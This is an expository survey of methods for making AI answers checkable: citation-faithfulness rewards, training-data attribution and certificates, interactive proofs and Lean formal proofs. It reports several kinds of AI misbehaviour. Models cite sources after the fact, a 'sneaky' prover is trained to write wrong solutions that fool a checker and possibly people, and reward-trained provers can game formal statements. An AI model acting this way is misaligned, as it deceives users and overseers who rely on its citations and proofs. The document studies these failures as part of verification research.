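The reward barely distinguishes one citation from another when the model can answer without the source. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 99.9% with or without any page, every citation scores close to zero. Post-rationalization is most likely in these cases. SelfCite also evaluates its models by citation recall and precision. These scores can show that training on influence leads to better-supported citations, but they don't directly show that the citations are more faithful.

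### A gate on the reward for correct answers

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a medical search agent with 7 billion parameters to earn credit for a correct answer only if it backs up its reasoning. With their settings, the reward is

R = A · G + 0.2V + 0.5F − 0.1N

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V is the share of searches that return something relevant, and N is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1. To calculate F, an entailment model scores each claim against the documents it cites. F is the average of these scores if they are all above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. The gate G is 1 when F is positive and 0 otherwise.

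Suppose the agent answers correctly after three relevant searches and makes three claims that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.75. The reward is 1 + 0.2 + 0.425 − 0.0375 ≈ 1.59. If the last claim scored 0.4 instead, the gate would close and the reward would fall to about −0.09. The gate therefore stops the agent from offsetting one unsupported claim with several good ones, as it could if the reward used only the average.

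The table compares three versions of the agent. A claim is unsupported if it has no citation or if none of its cited documents supports it. For the last two columns, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with documents for other questions or removed them.

| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Accuracy with irrelevant documents | Accuracy with no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
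| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Imitation, then a reward based on correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Imitation, then the gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The second row seems to conflict with Khan and Bhuyan, who found that rewarding correct answers did not improve citations and mostly did not worsen them. But one study measured whether citations supported the claims, while the other planted words to test what attracts a citation when the right passage is available. Chen and colleagues' agent also did its own searching, so it could retrieve one document and fill in the rest of its reasoning from memory.

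Despite its name, the "faithfulness" reward checks only whether the cited source supports the answer. The researchers acknowledge that it can't force the model to base its answer on that source. The last two columns show that, without relevant documents, the agent with the gated reward did much worse than the one rewarded for correct answers, which suggests that the gated agent's answers had come to depend on what it retrieved.

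The size of the drop is less certain. The normal accuracies match the averages on the full test sets to the second decimal place, while the altered runs used 800 questions, so the drop may compare results on different questions. Comparing agents within each of the last two columns doesn't have this problem. Some of the lost accuracy could also be caution, since the agent is instructed to report insufficient evidence, which would count as a wrong answer. The test covers the evidence as a whole, so it doesn't show that each claim depended on its own citation.

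### Coupling an explanation to a verifier

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to train the connection inside the model. Their models write a rationale and then a short claim that a program can check, such as whether a proof is valid. A small classifier predicts the program's verdict from the model's internal states during the rationale. Training adjusts the model to make these predictions more accurate, which forces information about the verdict into those states.

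With computer code, the classifier reached 98.6%, but the explanations were still wrong. Given a sorting function, one model correctly labelled its running time as O(n²) but then wrote that the function "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Part of the failure came from the training data, which paired code with mismatched explanations. Raising the weight on the classifier's loss 10,000-fold made no difference, because that loss acts on the model's internal states and not on the words it writes. Finding evidence of a source in a model's internal states therefore doesn't show that its written explanation reflects that source.

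The researchers also used FEVER, a dataset in which evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They kept the claim fixed and swapped the evidence. For example, "Curie won two Nobel Prizes" might appear first with a passage listing both prizes, then with a passage stating that she won only one. A system should change its verdict if it reads the evidence, but not if it guesses from the claim's wording.

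For a small model trained from scratch, a classifier given the states for the whole text followed the swapped evidence 97.2% of the time, compared with 39.0% for one given only the states for the evidence. Ananthula and Kumarappan take this difference to mean that the model relied on the claim's wording. That seems inconsistent with the design, because a classifier that used only the wording of a fixed claim couldn't follow a change in the evidence.

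A simpler explanation for the low score is the order of the text. The evidence appears to come before the claim, and this kind of model processes text from left to right, so its states for the evidence contain no information about the claim. The score may be low only because those states can't show whether the evidence supports a claim the model hasn't processed yet.

### Whether support is enough

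For a single claim that the reader checks, I think it's enough that the cited source supports the claim, whether or not the model used that source. Scholars often write down a fact they remember and look up the reference afterwards, and the reference is still useful.

Most readers check only a few claims and use the results to judge the rest, so it matters whether the model used the sources it cites. Suppose someone opens ten citations about famous scientists and finds that all ten support their claims. If the model relied on those pages, the reader has some reason to expect good answers about obscure scientists too. If it remembered the facts and then looked for matching pages, the ten successes are little evidence of how well it will answer questions where its memory is poor.

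In an example from Chen and colleagues, their agent without the gate recommended a suitable diabetes drug but claimed that a trial had shown a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial found a 14% reduction, and the 38% referred to cardiovascular deaths. Checking only the recommendation would miss this error. Checking whether sources support the model's claims on a representative sample of questions would also catch such errors, so knowing whether the model used its source helps most when new questions differ from those in the sample.

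This difference matters more in practice when a source is corrected. If a hospital lowers the maximum dose in its guideline, a model that relies on the guideline will give the new dose, while one that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the revised page. Readers who trust the citation without opening the page won't notice the error. The MedAgent-R1 experiment is only indirect evidence of this problem, because it used irrelevant documents rather than corrected ones, and it is sensible for a model to keep a correct answer when the documents are irrelevant.

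Relying on a source can also lead a model into error when the source is wrong. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models candidate answers from outside sources. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong candidates that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A faithful citation would let the reader trace such an error to its source, but wouldn't prevent it.

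A citation can also mislead readers about how the model reached its answer, even when the claim is true and the page supports it. Kawada and Kellis found that when they changed a model's answer by intervening inside the model, its stated verdict on the evidence could then change to match. Removing or altering the page and seeing whether the answer changes is therefore a better test than asking the model whether it used the page.

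Developers could avoid the false impression without changing how the model answers. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. An interface could also label a page as "found afterwards". *MCAIR* (2026) applies a similar standard to agents that must work from a particular file. If the file is missing, an agent may answer from general knowledge as long as it says so, but a polished answer with no warning counts as unfaithful. If the task was to count something in that file, an answer of 0 also counts as unfaithful, because the user would take it for a real count. An answer of −1 can pass if it reasonably signals failure.

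## Tracing claims to training data

A model that answers without retrieval has no page to cite, and its weights don't record which training documents it learned from that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. *Training-data attribution* is the attempt to identify those documents. Researchers use the term for three relations between a document and an output, and a document can have one without the others.

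| Relation | Test | A document that could pass for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| The document helped cause the output | Train the model again without the document and see whether the output becomes less likely | A biography of Curie, if few other documents give her birthplace |
| The document contains the same words | Search the training text for the words | A quiz that reads "True or false: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" |
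| The document is about something similar | Compare numerical representations of the two texts | A page about another physicist from Warsaw |

None of the three is the same as citation support. The quiz contains every word of the claim but doesn't assert it.

### Influence and its substitutes

For a training set D, a document d and a claim c, the causal relation can be written as

influence(d, c) = log P(c | trained on D) − log P(c | trained on D without d)

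This resembles the removal test for retrieved passages, except that each removal requires training a new model, which nobody can do for billions of documents. Influence functions avoid retraining by using gradients to estimate how the output would change if one example had slightly less weight in training. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider even this intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

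Even a perfect measurement of influence would have the same problem with overlapping sources as the removal test. Thousands of pages give Curie's birthplace, so each would have an influence near zero. A claim is likely to have a single identifiable cause only if it is rare in the training text.

Researchers also tend to define one relation between claims and training data but measure another. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a faster way to estimate influence, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. But the benchmark it uses gives credit for finding texts that express the same fact. A method that found the causes would score lower wherever they didn't state the fact, while an ordinary text search could score well without measuring influence.

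### Teaching a model to name its documents

Developers can also train a model to cite its training documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in only one document. They gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters to write the source document's identifier after its answer.

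The researchers trained the model on all the documents, with the identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

The result depended on the identifier's position. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could rarely cite documents from the second half, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to the separate facts in it. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both right about 42% of the time.

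Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Khalifa and colleagues also tried placing the identifier only at the end of each document and training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving its identifier. This produced reasonable citations and harmed the model's English predictions less, but the model took longer to write every answer.

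The surnames could have made the task too easy, since the model could guess from a question about Adelyn West that the identifier contained "wes". As a control, the researchers used random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, which can't be guessed this way, and the model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. Most of its success therefore came from a learned link between facts and documents. Each fact had a single source, so the right document was also the one the model had learned the fact from.

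*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, along with invented articles that the models could not have seen before. Each document was identified by its title, and the software let the model cite only titles in the collection, so it could not make one up.

The baseline, Passive Indexing, appends the document's title to each stretch of text. Active Indexing adds 2.75 billion tokens of exercises written by other language models, about seven times the size of the original collection. Some exercises are questions about the contents of a document identified by its title. Others require an answer that combines two to four documents, with a title after each claim. The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and for GPT-4.1 without extra training.

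| Questions | Documents | Passive Indexing | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| ELI5 | Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| RepliQA | Invented articles | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on these titles and could not be restricted to them. Active Indexing improved greatly on the baseline, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. The scoring for the last two rows accepts only one document per question, so it may reject some good citations.

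A further experiment on the invented articles shows that simple repetition fails because the model memorises titles without learning to use them as citations. After many passes over the articles and their titles, a passively indexed model could name the right title for 74.6% of articles when it had the full text, but for 6.0% when it had only the question and its own answer. With Active Indexing, whose exercises taught the model to use titles as citations, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

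A model can also cite the correct title by guessing. A one-billion-parameter Llama model with no indexing cited the right Wikipedia article for 59.6% of a set of trivia questions, but answered only 34.7% correctly. Wikipedia titles are usually the names of people, places and things, so the question often reveals the title. Active Indexing still had a precision of about 40% on invented articles whose titles gave little or no clue, so it doesn't work only by guessing.

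Some wrong citations would mislead a reader. The model was asked when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023. It gave the right date but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", when the date was in an article about intramural sports. The model had probably learned the date from that article and picked the title that best matched the question.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

Another approach is to keep specific facts out of the weights, so that the model has to look them up. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. Later work calls it a limited memory language model.

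They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents and trained a smaller model on the results to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact became a database entry such as (Marie Curie, birthplace) → Warsaw, and the database grew to 54.6 million entries. The training text then contained a lookup at each of these points, followed by the value. The training loss counts every token except the values that the lookups return:

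loss = −(sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t outside M)

M is the set of positions that hold returned values. Training rewards the model for writing the lookup and for continuing sensibly once it has the value, but not for predicting "Warsaw" as the result. When the trained model writes a lookup, software finds the entry with the closest wording and inserts its value into the text.

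A model with 382 million parameters and a database of facts scored 31.9% on FActScore, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2 7B, about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. The test suits this design because it scores biographies that models write, and the facts in the database come from Wikipedia.

Developers can also inspect the database and correct or delete an entry. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a benchmark of invented authors by removing the entries for some of them. In a statistical test, the model's answers about those authors were indistinguishable from those of a model that had never had the information. Removing the entries didn't harm the model's other abilities.

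It is less clear how much factual knowledge is still stored in the weights. With the database switched off, the model's FActScore fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, which Zhao and colleagues cite as evidence that it doesn't store the facts internally. But the ordinary model scored only 14.0%, so on this measure the two models' weights held about the same amount of knowledge. Better evidence comes from a test of completing factual sentences, where the model scored 38.5% without the database and the ordinary model scored 52.0%. The researchers acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights, so deleting a fact from the database doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer state it.

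*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao et al., 2026) replaces the rigid entries with short phrases copied word for word from the training text, each linked to its source document. Its larger database has about 2.2 billion phrases. A model with 360 million parameters scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. The paper reports that this score matches GPT-4o mini's and beats Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, the benchmark is meant to measure what models store in their weights. The small model was looking the answers up, and it scored 0.5% with lookups disabled.

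The newer design also makes the search query harder to inspect. The earlier model writes its query in words, so a reader could see that it had looked up (Pierre Curie, birthplace) by mistake. Feldman and colleagues' model searches with a list of numbers taken from its internal state, so a reader can see the retrieved phrase and its source document but not what the model was searching for. On questions about obscure subjects, most of the model's errors came from retrieving the wrong phrase. A reader who opened the source document would have a good chance of noticing such an error.

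### Searching trillions of tokens

Most existing models have neither identifiers nor a fact database. If their training text is available, software can still search it for the words of an answer. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search relies on a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it. Suppose an answer contains "born in Warsaw in 1867" and the training text doesn't. In the sorted list, the phrase would fall between entries such as "born in Warsaw and educated" and "born in Warsaw to a family". An entry that shares the longest opening with the phrase is always next to that place, so the software can find the longest match, "born in Warsaw", with one lookup.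 The software repeats the lookup from every position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

OLMoTrace then keeps the matches made of the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks all the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The slowest steps, finding the matches and fetching the documents, took 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

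A match often starts or ends partway through a claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the method to a model's biography of Celine Dion, where the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The second fragment ends before the name of the contest, so it isn't evidence of what she won. As with Quote-Tuning, every fragment of a false sentence may occur somewhere in the corpus.

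When a model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents. A user could open one, see the surrounding text and follow the URL to the original web page. Liu, Blanton and colleagues suggest using these documents as a starting point for fact-checking, but warn users not to treat them as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

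Small changes in wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, so the search returns short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method.

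### Texts that a model can complete after their removal

To find out whether a developer trained a model on a particular text, such as a novel, people often look for sequences of words that the text shares with the training data. Under a common definition, a text is a member of the training set if the two share at least one run of n tokens, where the researcher chooses n. If a model completes a long passage word for word, it seems natural to conclude that the passage was in the training set.

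In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining models, which establishes cause directly but takes a lot of compute. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 151,598 passages of 50 tokens whose second half it could reproduce from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

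The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Many of those it completed had near-duplicates in the remaining text, perhaps with one word changed, or shared shorter runs of words with it. Others followed a pattern that any competent model could continue, such as "Part I | Part II | Part III". When the researchers also deleted any stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the completion rate fell to about 1%.

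The 40% figure therefore shows how much the answer depends on n, not that models reproduce long texts without training on similar text. A search for exact copies misses the near-duplicates the model learned the passage from, and a search for runs of five tokens counts texts that share only a common phrase.

A developer could also exploit the definition to conceal the use of a text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on damaged versions of texts it had never seen. Some versions had random capitals, as in "CHalleNges iN quAntum cOmpUTing", and others had random text in place of some of the words. The model learned to complete the clean originals, although its training data shared no run of n tokens with them. By that definition, the originals were never in its training set, and a search for matching words would not find them.

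These results limit what an OLMoTrace search can show. If the search finds no match for a claim, the model may still have learned the claim from a document with different wording, as is usual for a fact such as Curie's birthplace. Even when the search finds a match, the model might have written the same words without that document.

### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt so far to build such links into a model. The model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. For any group of tokens it generates, it can show the parts of the input that affected them, the concepts that contributed to them, and related training data.

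**Concepts.** In an ordinary model, the last step multiplies a long list of numbers, the hidden state, by a separate list for each token in the vocabulary to give that token a score. Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before this step, which divides the hidden state into parts that add up to the whole. Because the last step is linear, the score for a token y divides in the same way:

score(y) = (sum of contributions from known concepts) + (contribution from unknown concepts) + residual

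The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs built from millions of documents. A trained annotator labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts, and the labels supervised the concept layer. The unknown concepts carry information that the library doesn't cover, and the residual is whatever remains.

Suppose "Warsaw" gets a score of 9, of which 4 comes from a concept for Polish cities, 1 from a concept for biography, 3 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. If a developer suppresses the Polish cities concept, the score falls to exactly 5. With ordinary models, researchers usually have to estimate such contributions after training, and they can't be sure that the model uses the concepts they find.

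The sum is exact, but it covers only the final step. The concept for Polish cities becomes active in the many layers before it, which are as hard to interpret as in any other model. The labels can also be wrong, because any division of the hidden state into parts would give an exact sum, whatever the parts were called. The value of the explanation therefore depends on how well each concept matches its label. Madsen and colleagues report that this match improves as models get larger.

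A more basic weakness is that the concepts show what an answer is about, but not whether it is true. If the model wrongly answered "Kraków", the concept for Polish cities would probably contribute just as much.

**Input.** To find out which words in a question affected an answer, researchers often remove a word and see what changes. An ordinary model isn't trained on text with gaps, so the gap itself may cause the change. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Its training procedure hides a random share of the tokens behind a special mask and has the model predict them, so the model learns to treat the mask as missing information. A researcher can mask "Marie" and "Curie" in a question about her birthplace. If the score for "Warsaw" drops, the researcher can be more confident that the missing name caused it.

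The third kind of report, on training data, is the closest to a citation but makes the weakest claim. Madsen and colleagues describe the step as retrieving "similar training data" from an index. They write that the reported input tokens "affect" the output and that the concepts "contribute" to it, but training data can be similar without doing either. If the model answers "Kraków", the search may return accurate pages about Curie's childhood in Warsaw because they are about the same subject. A similarity search doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without those pages. Developers can use them to look for the origin of an error, but readers shouldn't treat them as the answer's sources.

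**Effect on performance.** Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The extra computation alone could account for the gap, so this comparison can't show how much interpretability reduces performance. Guide Labs also trained series of smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer made performance slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow with scale. The layer takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs projects that it would take up less than 1% in the largest models.

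### What an outsider can check

These designs give an outsider different things to examine, provided that the developer releases the model and the data that go with it.

| Design | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Source-aware training and Active Indexing | Whether the named document exists and supports the claim | Whether the model learned the claim from it |
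| Limited memory language models | Which entry the model retrieved, and whether the answer changes when someone edits it | Whether the weights also hold the fact |
| OLMoTrace | Whether the words occur in the training text, and in what context | Whether those documents had any effect |
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept added to a score, and how the score changes when a word is masked | Which documents taught the model the claim |

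A perfect trace, like a citation, may lead to a page that is wrong. The developer can still use it to find where the error came from. In a limited memory model, the developer can then correct one entry. Deleting the page and retraining an ordinary model might not be enough, because other pages may repeat the mistake.

The larger obstacle is that companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it. They can still open a public document that a model names, but they can't confirm that the developer trained the model on it. OLMoTrace would work on a closed corpus if the company ran it, though users would have to trust that the index was complete. Companies also have reasons to refuse, since the search can expose copyrighted text and personal information. As Huang and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish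 a summary of their training content. A summary might list Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages, but nobody could use it to trace a sentence about Marie Curie to the page the model learned it from.

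## Proofs and certificates

For some claims, a model can supply a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets a checker confirm the answer without trusting the model or any source. Tracing a claim to a document, by contrast, still requires the reader to trust the document. Certificates work only if the checker has *soundness*, meaning that it almost never accepts a wrong answer, whoever produced it. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a useful checker also needs *completeness*, meaning that every right answer has some certificate it will accept.

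### A certificate for a greatest common divisor

Suppose a model claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. Along with its answer d, the model gives two whole numbers u and v, which may be negative. For positive inputs a and b, the checker accepts if d is positive, d divides both a and b, and

ua + vb = d

Here the model gives u = 1 and v = −1. The checker confirms that 212 = 4 × 53, that 159 = 3 × 53 and that 212 − 159 = 53.

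The divisions show that 53 is a common divisor, and the equation shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both a and b also divides ua + vb, which equals d, so it can't exceed d. A wrong answer fails at least one of these checks. The number 1 divides both inputs, but 212u + 159v is always a multiple of 53, so no integers u and v produce 1. The number 106 satisfies the equation with u = 2 and v = −2, but it doesn't divide 159.

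This argument applies to every pair of inputs and every possible certificate, so it holds whether the model is reliable, error-prone or built to deceive. The checker also does less work than the model, since it needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, and never has to find u and v.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to work with a checker of this kind. The checker V is an ordinary program that people write by hand and prove sound, and it may question the model over several rounds before it decides. Its soundness error s is a limit that holds for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover P:

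Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s

For the divisor checker, s is 0. A model is β-self-proving if, on inputs drawn from a stated distribution,

Pr[V accepts the model's answer] ≥ β

Soundness is a property of V, so a person can prove from V's rules that it holds for every input. The success rate β depends on a trained network, and researchers can only estimate it by testing on samples. A model that is 96% self-proving might fail on every pair of a certain kind, and a user whose inputs come from a different distribution might see far more failures. But those failures appear as rejections, so the user knows about them. Together, the two guarantees imply that the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

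Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In one, transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier V accepted. Examples are easy to produce for common divisors, because a version of Euclid's algorithm finds d, u and v by repeated division. Where solutions are hard to find, developers can sometimes work backwards, for example by multiplying two primes to get a number whose factors they already know. The drawback is that the model may learn patterns specific to the program that made the examples.

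The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no examples. The model writes its own answers and certificates, and training reinforces those that V accepts. The model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise it gets no reward to learn from.

Tests of both methods used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, numbers up to 10,000, and 1,000 test pairs that were not in the training data.

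| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, and including them worked best by a wide margin. Those runs took about 75 minutes each, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month on the same machine.

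A rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, so a user who gets one should ask again. After plain transcript learning, V rejected 39.7% of answers, but only 1.2% of all answers were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct but had a bad certificate.

The experiment shows that the idea works on a problem that computers could already solve instantly. Each new ability would need its own checker and, with present methods, its own model. Amit and colleagues also count reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common technique, as an implementation of their idea. That technique often scores a model by comparing its final answer with a known one. This is a good reward during training, but it gives no certificate to a user with a new question, because nobody has a known answer to compare with.

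### Proof by questioning

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a standard example in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. The prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it was.

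If the networks differ, a capable enough prover always knows. If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no trace of where it came from, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is

(1/2)²³ ≈ 1 in 8.4 million

Unlike the divisor checker, this one can accept a false claim, but the user can make that as unlikely as they want by adding rounds.

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that exchanges between a prover and a verifier can verify the answer to any yes/no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. Shu and colleagues tested how well current models perform as provers on 100 tasks in a benchmark called Merlin-Bench.

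OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 tasks over three runs. It passed 25 of the 36 that needed a single certificate, 21 of the 40 that needed an exchange, and 16 of the 24 that used existing proof-checking tools. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 41 in all. In the run that the researchers analysed, Sol had found the right method in eight of the exchanges it failed. It failed those for other reasons, such as breaking the protocol or running out of time.

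The scores depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. They excluded any task that Sol could not complete within ten minutes even with the reference solution.

### A small model as the checker

For most questions, nobody knows how to write a sound checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small language model to check solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in two roles. It earned a reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

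Training went in rounds. The small model first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds, and then the prover trained against it. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of the attempts at that problem, the reward was

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

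A wrong solution with V′ = 0.8 therefore earned 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful one. Judges that score citations have a weakness, which is that reinforcement learning tends to find the errors they miss. Kirchner and colleagues addressed this by deliberately searching for such errors and training the next checker on them.

They also wanted solutions that people could check, so they gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over the rounds of the game, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems.

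The helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suspect this loss would shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers. They also found, in a pilot study with design flaws, that contractors did worse on sneaky solutions from later rounds. If that result holds up, training a model to fool a small checker also makes it better at fooling people.

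The small checkers became harder to fool. After the first round, 8,000 training steps were not enough for any of three kinds of attack to break a checker with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A checker with a thousandth remained breakable until the fifth round.

These tests don't establish soundness, because a fourth kind of attack or a longer run might succeed. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a checker against every sneaky prover. They prove that an ideal version of the game, in which the prover can be any function, leads to a sound and complete checker, but training real networks isn't guaranteed to reach that ideal. A few lines of algebra show that no prover can deceive the divisor checker, but nobody has a comparable argument for a neural network with millions of weights.

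*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes methods that limit false acceptance for every strategy a prover might use from those that limit only the average error over a set of tasks. A trained checker can provide at most the second kind of limit. The same is true of a person with 45 seconds to check, since people make mistakes.

### Proofs in Lean

Certificates are most developed in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" in other languages, and a proof is an object of that type. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules of logic to check that the object has that type. The kernel also checks any proof found by Lean's search tools, so neither a bug in those tools nor a deceptive model should get a false theorem accepted. The user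 has to trust the kernel and any axioms that the proof assumes. The word "sorry" marks a step as unproved, and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to learn to write proofs in Lean, with Lean checking whether each attempt succeeded. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

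Models have since been used in mathematical research. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its model Astra. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then produced a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs contains a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

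On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that about half of the results had not been fully verified before publication.

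Errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which left 719, and revised 14 others. Lean would normally reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps. The correctness of a proof in ordinary prose is hard to establish without expert review, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and reviewing hundreds of manuscripts requires many experts.

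Writing a formal proof needn't take longer than finding the result. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

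### When the formal statement differs from the prose

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so somebody still has to decide whether that statement means the same thing as the prose. For example, Amit and colleagues describe the divisor checker's rule without requiring d to be positive. Read literally, the rule also accepts −53, with u = −1 and v = 1, because −53 divides both 212 and 159. A proof that the checker enforces the written rule would not show that it is the rule they intended. The omission probably made no difference to their experiment, and adding "d is positive" fixes it.

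Lean's conventions can mislead in similar ways. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Division by zero also gives 0, so Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. A mathematician who reads this as ordinary arithmetic will misunderstand what the proof shows. A statement is also provable if nothing meets its conditions, as with "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square." If a model translates a hard conjecture into Lean and adds one condition too many, it may prove something trivial, and the kernel will accept it. Training that rewards every accepted proof would encourage this, unless someone other than the model sets the formal statement first.

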